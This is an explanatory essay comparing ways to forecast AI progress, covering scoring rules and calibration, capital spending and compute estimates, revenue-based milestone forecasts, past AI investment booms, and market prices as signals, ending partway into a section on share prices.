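# How to forecast the course of AI: money and insider contact compared with surveys, trends and tournaments

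## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means estimating how capable AI will become, how soon, and with what consequences for the economy and society. Officials use these estimates to plan regulation, investors to decide where to put money, and AI companies to choose what to research next. For decades the predictions were mostly informal, and nobody systematically tracked how they turned out. Many forecasters now state probabilities, and several organisations score forecasts against outcomes.

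A forecaster can follow capital flows and talk to insiders, or work from judgments and measurements that outsiders can inspect. Capital flows are the sums that companies and investors commit to chips, data centres, power and start-ups, and they show what people with a great deal to lose are betting on. Insider contact means conversation with people who work at AI companies or have private access to them, and it provides information they have not published. Surveys collect specialists' opinions, trend extrapolation extends the curve of past measurements, and forecasting tournaments collect probabilities from people who compete on questions with a definite answer.

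### Four targets

People use the phrase "AI forecast" for at least four things. One is how fast scores will rise on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for testing AI systems. Another is the direction of research and products, such as which training technique a company will commit to, or whether its next product will answer questions or work alone for hours. A third is the date of a milestone, usually some version of human-level AI. A fourth is AI's effect on economic output, wages and jobs.

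The milestone causes the most confusion because its date depends so heavily on its definition. Two forecasters whose dates are ten years apart may simply be using different definitions. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, reports that a fellow forecaster, Misha Yagudin, knew of at least five ways to make a precise question out of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can).

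Two forecasters may also have different events in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its spread into ordinary products and from its visible effects on productivity and employment. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster than electric motors (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay may be shorter for AI, but there is no reason to assume that it will be zero.

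Each forecasting method suits only the questions its evidence bears on. Trend extrapolation needs a series of past measurements, so it works for benchmark scores but not for predicting which new technique a company will try. An employee of that company may already know, since much of the relevant work is unpublished, but has no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals or law firms will change their routines. Spending plans are informative about how much computing power will exist in two years, because companies have to order chips and put up buildings before they can use them. They are much less informative about when human-level AI will arrive because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a firm may spend out of fear that a rival will get there first, whatever date it expects.

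Surveys can cover all four targets, since one can ask a specialist about any of them. But knowing a field and forecasting it are separate skills, and a specialist who answers all four questions with equal ease may have good grounds for only one of the answers. Tournament forecasters often have practice at forecasting but little knowledge of AI.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals, and give their lowest rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact. The ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how often it has led to a correct date, so a high rating for investment does not justify using a spending plan to predict the year AGI will arrive.

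### Turning a forecast into a number

A forecast can be scored once its question is resolved, which means settled by a rule that the question's author fixed in advance. "Will AI be able to reason by 2028?" can't be resolved this way because it has no such rule. A question that can be is "Will any AI system exceed 90 percent on this benchmark, according to its official leaderboard, by 31 December 2028?" People with very different views about AI can check the leaderboard and agree on the answer.

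The most common score for such questions is the one Brier proposed in 1950. If p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the Brier score for one question is (p − y)², and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50 percent to everything gives 0.25. The logarithmic score is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.69 with natural logarithms.

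Here are three invented questions with both scores.

| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes 90% on a named benchmark this year | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| A named company raises its spending on data centres this year | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| A named lab releases its next model by June | 0.3 | no | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.097 | 0.36 |

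The logarithmic entry in the third row comes from 0.7, the probability the forecaster left for "no".

The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome because the plain gap rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70 percent chance. Under the plain gap, her expected penalty is 0.42 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain, so she does better by overstating her confidence. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes q and states p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Her forecast affects only the second term, which is zero only when she states what she believes. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) sets out the general theory, in which the logarithmic score also qualifies. Counting correct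 calls does not qualify. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, the count depends only on which side of 50 percent a forecast falls, so forecasts of 51 percent and 99 percent get the same credit.

Both scores reward honesty, but they differ in how heavily they penalize a confident miss. In the earlier example, the lab's new model did not appear by June. If the forecaster had given it a 90 percent chance, the Brier penalty would have been 0.81 and the logarithmic penalty 2.30. At 99 percent the penalties would have been 0.98 and 4.61, and at 99.9 percent they would have been 0.998 and 6.91. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, so going from 99 percent to 100 percent adds only about 0.02. The logarithmic penalty rises by about 2.3 with each further nine. It is infinite for a forecaster who says 100 percent and is wrong, and that forecaster's average stays infinite however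 many later forecasts succeed.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose three forecasters favour the same answer on each of ten questions, and nine of those answers are right. Anna says 80 percent every time, Ben says 90 and Carla says 99. Their Brier scores are 0.100, 0.090 and 0.098 (lower is better), so Carla ranks ahead of Anna. Their logarithmic scores are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.47 (again, lower is better), which puts Carla last. Ben, whose stated confidence matched his hit rate, ranks first under both rules. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that strictly proper rules agree about the ideal forecaster but can disagree about all the others, even with unlimited data. This matters in practice because the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

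The choice between the logarithmic and Brier scores depends on the consequences of a mistake. According to *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011), the logarithmic score favours forecasters who err on the side of caution. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) allows that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence does less harm. When the question is whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe, the difference between 1 percent and one in a million matters enormously for planning but barely changes the Brier score.

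### Calibration, baselines and the median

The things Ben called 90 percent likely happened nine times in ten, so he was well calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Judging it takes a good number of resolved questions, and ten is too few to tell skill from luck.

Calibration is also easy to fake. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) gives the example of a person who says "50 percent" before each toss of a fair coin. These forecasts are very well calibrated but useless. A low Brier score can also mislead if the forecaster picked easy questions.

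To tell whether a Brier score of 0.1 is impressive, we need to compare it with the score of a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should be able to beat on the same questions. One such rule is to predict that nothing will change. Another is to predict that the recent trend will continue, which for AI is usually harder to beat because the recent trend has been steep on many benchmarks. A poll of educated non-specialists can also serve as a baseline.

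Baselines beat people more often than one might expect. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Individual forecasters, including the specialists, did no better than either "no change" or trend extrapolation, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

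Sempere warns against taking too much comfort from forecasts of "no change", which score well until a change comes. Suppose the chance of a pandemic is 2 percent each year. In every year without one, a forecaster who says 2 percent gets a Brier penalty of 0.0004, and a forecaster who says zero gets none. The better forecaster therefore has the worse record until a pandemic arrives, which takes fifty years on average. If it arrives in year fifty, their average penalties are 0.0196 and 0.0200, a difference hardly anyone would notice. (Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster who said zero gets an infinite penalty.) A short record in a calm period is therefore poor evidence about who will see a sharp break coming.

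Taking the median, or middle value, of many people's forecasts improves accuracy fairly dependably. If five people say 10, 20, 25, 40 and 90 percent, the median is 25, while the average is 37 because the 90 percent forecast pulls it up. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, though asking more people does not remove an error that everyone shares. In the Forecasting Research Institute's data, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation.

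### Inside view and outside view

Scores apply to the finished forecast, however the forecaster arrived at it. The most useful distinction between ways of forecasting goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Forecasters who take the inside view reason from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the progress so far, while those who take the outside view set the details aside and ask how similar cases turned out.

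In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman tells how he learned the difference. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year he had everyone write down how much longer the draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said about 40 percent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or needed more than ten. He also thought this team was slightly below average, and it took eight more years to finish the book.

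Kahneman calls the accuracy of that second estimate a fluke and does not offer it as proof. He argues that past cases give a "baseline prediction" to adjust as one learns more, and that people who start from the plan usually leave out the many individually unlikely events that can derail it. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces overly optimistic forecasts in organisations to the same source.

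A forecaster who spends the week talking to AI developers gets a great deal of the inside view, while one with a spreadsheet of past trends has mostly the outside view. Fox had both, and that is the detail in the story that matters most for choosing between them. He knew the histories of the other teams, but his own guess stayed in the optimistic middle of the group until somebody asked him about those teams. Insiders can be an excellent source of base rates if the forecaster asks how long the last five projects took rather than how the present one is going.

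The outside view is also awkward for AI because the answer depends on which similar cases are chosen. Human-level AI might be compared to electricity, computer software, or earlier waves of AI enthusiasm that faded, and each comparison gives a different date. LessWrong's *inside outside view* notes that people now use "outside view" to mean more than reasoning from a class of past cases, so it is worth checking which cases a person has in mind before giving the label any weight.

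### Why long-range forecasts seldom get a score

The most obvious obstacle to scoring long-range forecasts is the wait, since nobody in 2026 can check a forecast about 2045. Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts that had come due, with a minimum range of ten years, and found little he could use. Some were precise enough to judge, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Many were too vague, like the 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which leaves unclear whether a program that passes IQ tests and can do nothing else would qualify. The forecasters rarely attached probabilities, and nobody seems to have gone back to check the forecasts from even the best-known exercises.

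Even a precise forecasting question can lose its value if the benchmark it relies on becomes outdated. MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, was hard when it appeared in 2020, and the language model GPT-3 scored about 43 percent. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that the leading models then clustered in the high 80s, which left the test of little use for comparing them. A question written in 2020 about MMLU scores in 2030, however carefully worded, would have stopped being useful within a few years.

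The largest AI questions raise further problems for scoring and incentives. If the question is whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, a "yes" would come too late to be useful to anyone. Sempere adds that forecasters have little incentive to bet on unimaginable wealth, because the prize would be worth very little in a world that rich. A forecast of high risk may also prompt people to reduce the risk, and the forecast then looks wrong because people acted on it.

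So forecasters fall back on short-range questions. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that did much to make superforecasters (people with the best records in such contests) famous, ran for one to six months. Its leader, Philip Tetlock, wrote in 2015 that he knew of no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out beyond the obvious. Sempere cites more encouraging evidence from a 2023 study, in which experts achieved a Brier score of 0.07 on 25-year forecasts. But those forecasts concerned slow-moving variables, for which predicting "no change" does well, so the score means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

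For AI, forecasters usually substitute short-run questions, such as next year's benchmark scores or investment, for long-run ones. These resolve soon enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes, but doing well on them may not make someone more trustworthy about 2040. Sempere suspects that short-run questions teach people that things change more slowly than they think, which could mislead them over decades. In the only direct test so far, a small one by the Forecasting Research Institute, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, so the scores gave no reason to favor either the worried or the unworried forecasters. The institute's next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

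## Investment as a sign and a cause of AI progress

Forecasters can look at what companies are paying for now rather than wait until 2030 for a score. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled in spring 2026. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, which for these companies now means mostly data centres and the machines inside them.

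One reason to follow such sums is that companies can lose money if they misjudge AI progress. An executive who predicts human-level AI at a conference loses little if it fails to arrive, while one who spends $50 billion on servers has about six years to earn the money back. Six years is the useful life Alphabet gave for its servers on an earnings call quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Large buyers also know things that outsiders don't, such as how many customers are waiting and how well unreleased products work. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Outsiders cannot audit that statement, but they can see that Microsoft kept building.

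Investment is a cause of AI progress as well as a sign of it, because capex pays for the computing power that developers use to make better systems. Even a company that invests for bad reasons adds to the supply of computing power. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, attributes much of the progress so far to growth in that supply.

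Heavy spending on AI is weaker evidence that executives expect progress than it seems, because they mostly spend shareholders' money, and some spend it out of fear of a rival. The argument that investment causes progress holds whatever their motives, provided that every step from the spending to the finished system works.

### From dollars to capability

Capex pays for chips, buildings and power equipment. These provide computing power, which companies divide between developing new models and serving the users of existing ones. A forecaster has to estimate how much computing power the spending will provide, how much of it will go to development, and whether that development will produce a more capable system.

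Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. At that price $725 billion would buy about 16 gigawatts, but it will buy less because not all of it goes into AI. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the rest of the industry's money goes on data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

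Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $196 billion for the AI chips sold worldwide in 2025. Even if the four companies had bought all of them, chips would have made up less than half of their $410 billion.

A dollar also buys more computing each year. Epoch divides the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Chips bought in 2024 gave only 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, but chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more than those bought in 2024, because a new generation of Nvidia chips accounted for most of the spending by then.

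The table below traces the effect of capex growth from 2025 to 2026 on the computing power used for the largest single training run. The first two factors come from the figures above, and the other two are assumptions chosen only to show how quickly the uncertainty builds up.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in capex ($410bn to $725bn) | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Gain in performance per dollar | × 1.23 | × 1.49 | × 1.91 |
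| Change in the share of capex spent on AI chips (assumed) | × 0.8 | × 1 | × 1.2 |
| **Growth in computing power bought** | **1.7** | **2.6** | **4.1** |
| Change in the share going to the largest training run (assumed) | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 2 |
| **Growth in the largest training run** | **0.9** | **2.6** | **8.1** |

(Epoch's 49 percent is net of inflation. In current dollars the rate is 45 percent, and the middle figure still rounds to 2.6.)

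So a forecaster who knows the exact spending can still expect anything from a slightly smaller training run to one eight times as large. The extremes are unlikely, since every factor would have to err in the same direction. But the middle of the range is less certain than "capex will rise by 77 percent" suggests, and it describes chips purchased, some of which will go unused until a building is ready.

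The assumption about the largest training run deserves the widest range. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier companies. Those companies use only a little of theirs on the final training run for a model they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs accounted for about 12 percent of this kind of spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies.

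The last step is to estimate capability from computing power. The usual assumption is that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same amount to a capability score. Under this assumption, a twofold error in the computing estimate matters less than it would if capability rose in proportion to computing power. Better methods also raise the score without extra computing power, so spending accounts for only part of the progress.

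OpenAI's GPT-5 shows what can go wrong in the chain from investment to AI progress. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around a hundred times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. This is an estimate, because OpenAI publishes neither figure, but Epoch explains it in detail. Developers first pre-train a language model on huge amounts of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Around September 2024, they found ways to get much more out of post-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer who used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

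OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks this would have taken more experiments and more time than the company had while rivals were ahead of it in coding. Epoch analyst Josh You told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5's coding as a disaster compared with that of a smaller model from its rival Anthropic.

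Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet the final training run shrank and the new model was better at many useful tasks. Someone who inferred from rising capex that models would improve would have been right, but would have misjudged the direction of research if they had also expected bigger training runs. That direction is what an investor in a particular technique most needs to know. The extra money probably still helped, by paying for the experiments that made the cheaper method work.

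Forecasters who watch only the big spenders may also miss progress elsewhere, because once a leading company has found out what works, others may be able to copy it for far less. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu looked for signs that such followers can skip the costly experiments, but found the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

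### Plans, contracts and money spent

News reports often put investment plans and firmer spending guidance side by side. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced the Stargate data centre project in 2025 with a headline figure of $500 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That was a plan, and companies can easily abandon plans. The annual capex guidance that companies give shareholders is firmer, though they revise it too. In Fitzgerald's tally, the four companies' combined guidance for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, and was $720–740 billion in October.

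A signed contract is stronger evidence than guidance, because breaking it costs money. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun. The purchase commitments alone equal more than four years of capex at the 2026 rate, but they also cover inventory and energy, so not all of that money is for chips.

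The most certain figures are for money already spent. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion in spending by the four companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives $207 billion. Fitzgerald includes assets that Amazon acquired through finance leases, which probably explains most of the difference. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!*, on the Turkish site Hisse.net, reports $496.7 billion for the first nine months of 2026, against $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025. The companies' operations brought in $498 billion in that nine-month period of 2026, so capex used almost all of it.

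This matters for forecasting because operating cash alone cannot sustain the growth in capex. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capex than their operations generated in cash. Together with Microsoft and Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The article also reports a Bank of America estimate that capex by the large data centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, though the companies themselves have said only that spending will rise substantially. Epoch's study of Anthropic concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power, even though the leading AI developers plan projects that cost far more than their current profits.

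AI developers rent much of their computing capacity from larger companies, so adding their budgets to those companies' capital spending would count some of the money twice. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget.

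All these sums take time to turn into computing power. According to Epoch, the first phase of Meta's Hyperion data centre will probably not be running until January 2028. The slowest component determines the delay, and in 2025 that was advanced packaging (the assembly of chips and memory into one unit) and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it had lost faith in AI. A building that opens in 2028 reflects a decision made around 2025 or 2026, so current capex is a somewhat outdated guide to what executives believe today, and new contracts are a better one.

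Circular financing, in which a supplier helps pay for its customer's purchases, makes spending even harder to interpret. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and the AI company reports $10 billion in new funding. Only the chip maker took a risk, so it would be a mistake to count the two figures as $20 billion of confidence in AI. If the chips cost $3 billion to produce, the chip maker has acquired a $10 billion stake for a net $3 billion.

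In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced an arrangement of this general kind, under which Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. It was a letter of intent, so it counted as a plan rather than a contract. Finance.ua reports that a year later Meta announced it would issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Such deals weaken the argument that spending reveals independent belief in AI progress, but spending can still cause progress because the chips exist and run however they were financed. The deals do put future spending at risk, because a supplier that finances its customers loses both sales and investments if demand disappoints.

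### Revenue as an anchor

Revenue avoids some of these problems because customers pay for what a system can already do. It is usually reported as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. Neither company had booked that much revenue over a year, and a run rate exaggerates annual revenue if it is based on an unusually good month.

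In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used revenue to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The team plots the leading developer's annualized revenue against its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The team extends that curve, guesses how much revenue the leading company would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder, and works out when the leading developer's score will reach the corresponding level.

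The index has an advantage over extending revenue through time because it can slow down or speed up. If data centre construction stalls, the model forecasts slower growth in capability and therefore in revenue.

A simplified calculation shows how the answer depends on the growth rate and on the run rate that corresponds to the milestone. If the company starts from a run rate of $70 billion and the milestone corresponds to $1 trillion, a figure invented for this example, it gets there in about 14 months at tenfold annual growth, 20 months at fivefold and 29 months at threefold. If the milestone corresponds to $3 trillion instead, the fivefold case takes 28 months. The method is attractive because tripling the least certain number in the calculation adds only eight months, but it works only while growth stays extraordinarily fast.

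Growth that fast seldom lasts. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since reaching $1 billion, but only sevenfold a year since July 2025, and it called extending such trends an aggressive way to forecast. The AI Futures team also expects a slowdown and uses five- to sevenfold a year as its median estimate of the current rate.

The team also acknowledges that revenue depends on how much computing power a company reserves for customers and on the margin it charges them, neither of which measures capability. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's update adds that competition between similar models could hold revenue down while capability rises. Another comment argues that much of the revenue in 2026 came from corporate pilot schemes and vendor-financed deals. Pilots are a real concern because a company can buy a year of AI service just to test whether it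 needs it.

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at the companies they study. They also extrapolate the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and all three approaches gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this agreement as some reason for more confidence. The reason is modest, because the same people chose the parameters for all three approaches, largely by judgment, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

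### What forecasters expected in 2022

Reliable forecasts of investment would be useful because many models of AI progress use investment as an input. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament predicted how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, compared their predictions with the inputs of an Epoch model that estimates when AI will transform the economy.

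| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35m (2024) | $60m (2024) | $60m (2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was probably already too low when they submitted it. Epoch later estimated that GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, had cost $40–50 million, but OpenAI had not yet released the model, so outsiders could not have known this. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, cost around $500 million to train, and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so OpenAI must have done most of that training by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was therefore too low by a factor of about ten. At 11 percent growth a year, the top of their range, $35 million would have taken about 25 years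 to reach $500 million.

Epoch's inputs simply extended the historical trend, and they did better without doing well. Growth of 34 to 91 percent a year from $60 million in 2023 gives $108–220 million in 2025, less than half of what Grok 4 seems to have cost. (The range describes average growth over many years, so a single year outside it does not refute it.)

The forecasters gave sensible reasons. Some teams observed that training costs had held steady at around $10 million for several years and that large technology companies were cutting budgets. Others expected a shortage of data to keep models small, or thought that earlier spending had been for status. Teams with higher forecasts pointed to competition between rich companies and argued that AI would attract more money as it created more value. These teams had the better argument. The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before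 OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off that competition.

The error greatly affects forecast dates. With its own inputs, Epoch's model gave 2036 as the median year for transformative AI, which Hadshar's comparison defines as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15 percent. The median moved to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs for spending and algorithmic progress, and to 2052 with the experts' inputs. Spending growth contributed more to the shift than any other factor. The superforecasters did not accept the model, and gave such growth in world output a chance of under 4 percent by 2070. But anyone who accepts the model has good reason to check the investment figures every quarter instead of relying on a forecast from 2022.

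### Booms that misled

Heavy investment in AI has gone wrong before. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $400 million (approximately) programme to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge, converse in ordinary language and translate. Britain then put £350 million into its Alvey programme, and the American defence research agency DARPA spent roughly $1 billion on Strategic Computing. Both were largely reacting to Japan, so the three programmes were not independent signs of progress in AI. The Japanese researchers built working parallel computers and software for logical inference, but by 1992 ordinary computers had become fast and cheap. Industry had little use for the project's software, so the ministry gave it away.

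Companies were meanwhile buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and the early results were good. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure customers' computer orders, and by 1986 estimated that it saved $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988, on the promise that software would take over much of the work of scarce experts. But the rules proved expensive to maintain and failed on unforeseen cases. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, and a number of the firms closed. The boom had real customers and revenue, so the fact that AI companies have them today does not by itself rule out a similar ending.

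Self-driving cars attracted far more money. The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion in investments and acquisitions between 2014 and 2017. Ford promised in 2016 to have fully autonomous cars in ride services by 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business of its subsidiary Cruise in 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. But Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was selling more than 250,000 rides a week by spring 2025.

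These cases show that large sums can accompany badly wrong predicted dates, but not how often, because the cases were chosen for having disappointed. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) uses a fairer sample. It follows 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004, whatever became of them later. It tests whether firms funded in a "hot" quarter, when investors were backing many others, turned out differently.

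A new firm funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile of investment activity) had a 20 percent chance of going bankrupt, compared with 35 percent for one funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile). But among the firms that went public, those funded in busy quarters were worth about $54 million more on the day they did so, in a sample where the median value was $151 million. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot times investors still fund everything they would have funded before, "plus new, more radical things get money as well."

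A boom in funding might simply follow a boom in good ideas. To separate the two, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money leveraged buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. These funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should depend little on the quality of new technology. But pension funds and university endowments tend to invest in buyouts and venture capital together, so when buyout funds raise more, venture investors also have more to spend. This extra money still led venture investors to fund riskier start-ups.

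Some of the money invested in AI start-ups has nothing to do with what investors have learned about AI, so total investment overstates how much they know. A wave of bankruptcies would not prove that they had invested foolishly, however, because hot markets have both more failures and bigger successes. Even good investors cannot say in advance which firms will succeed. Bessemer Ventures passed up a chance to invest in Google, while Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million and sold its stake for $4 billion.

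Defenders of the method can reply that investors often correctly predict what will be built but not when. Self-driving cars support this, since a growing service now exists, years later than promised. The Fifth Generation project fits less well. Computers now converse and translate, as its planners hoped, but this came around thirty years later than they expected, and it relies on neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text rather than the logical inference that the project funded.

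The reply also needs a time limit, because without one no boom could ever be evidence against it. A government preparing for job losses gains little from a forecast that comes true three decades late, and an investor may be bankrupt by then. Current spending does support a narrower forecast of when new computing power will be ready. Delivery schedules for chips and data centres slip by months, as Microsoft's did, while developers' target dates for what they will do with the computing power have slipped by decades.

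## Interest rates, share prices and prediction markets as forecasts

Capex figures come out four times a year and reflect the decisions of a few executives. Share and bond prices change every trading day, and anyone with money to invest can move them a little. An investor who learns that a company's product is about to succeed has a reason to buy its shares before others find out, and her buying pushes the price up. Someone watching the price can then infer that buyers have good news about the company, even if they haven't shared it.

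A market price can combine what different traders know, even when none of them knows everything relevant. One trader may know that a government agency has placed a large order, and another that a mine is hiring. Each buys for her own reason, and the price rises to reflect both pieces of information.

### The metal in the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, which then did research for the American military. He and his colleagues wanted to know which metal fuelled the new hydrogen bomb, but Herman Kahn, who knew, refused to tell them. Alchian used a government yearbook to find which companies produced the likely metals, and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. The share price of one, the Lithium Corporation of America, had risen sharply. Alchian circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and the head of RAND promptly had him withdraw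 it.

The memo no longer exists, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, redid the work from old newspaper listings. Newhard used the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, which is most probably the one Alchian had in mind. It was the first US test of a bomb fuelled by a lithium compound.

| Company | Metal | Change in March 1954 | Change in all of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | lithium | +28% | +461% |
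| Metal Hydrides | thorium | +20% | +62% |
| American Smelting | thallium | +15% | +61% |
| Beryllium Corporation | beryllium | −5% | +64% |
| Dow Jones average | | +2% | +43% |

Lithium Corporation's share price had also risen by 73 percent in the two months before the test. The public did not learn that the March explosion came from a hydrogen bomb until two weeks later.

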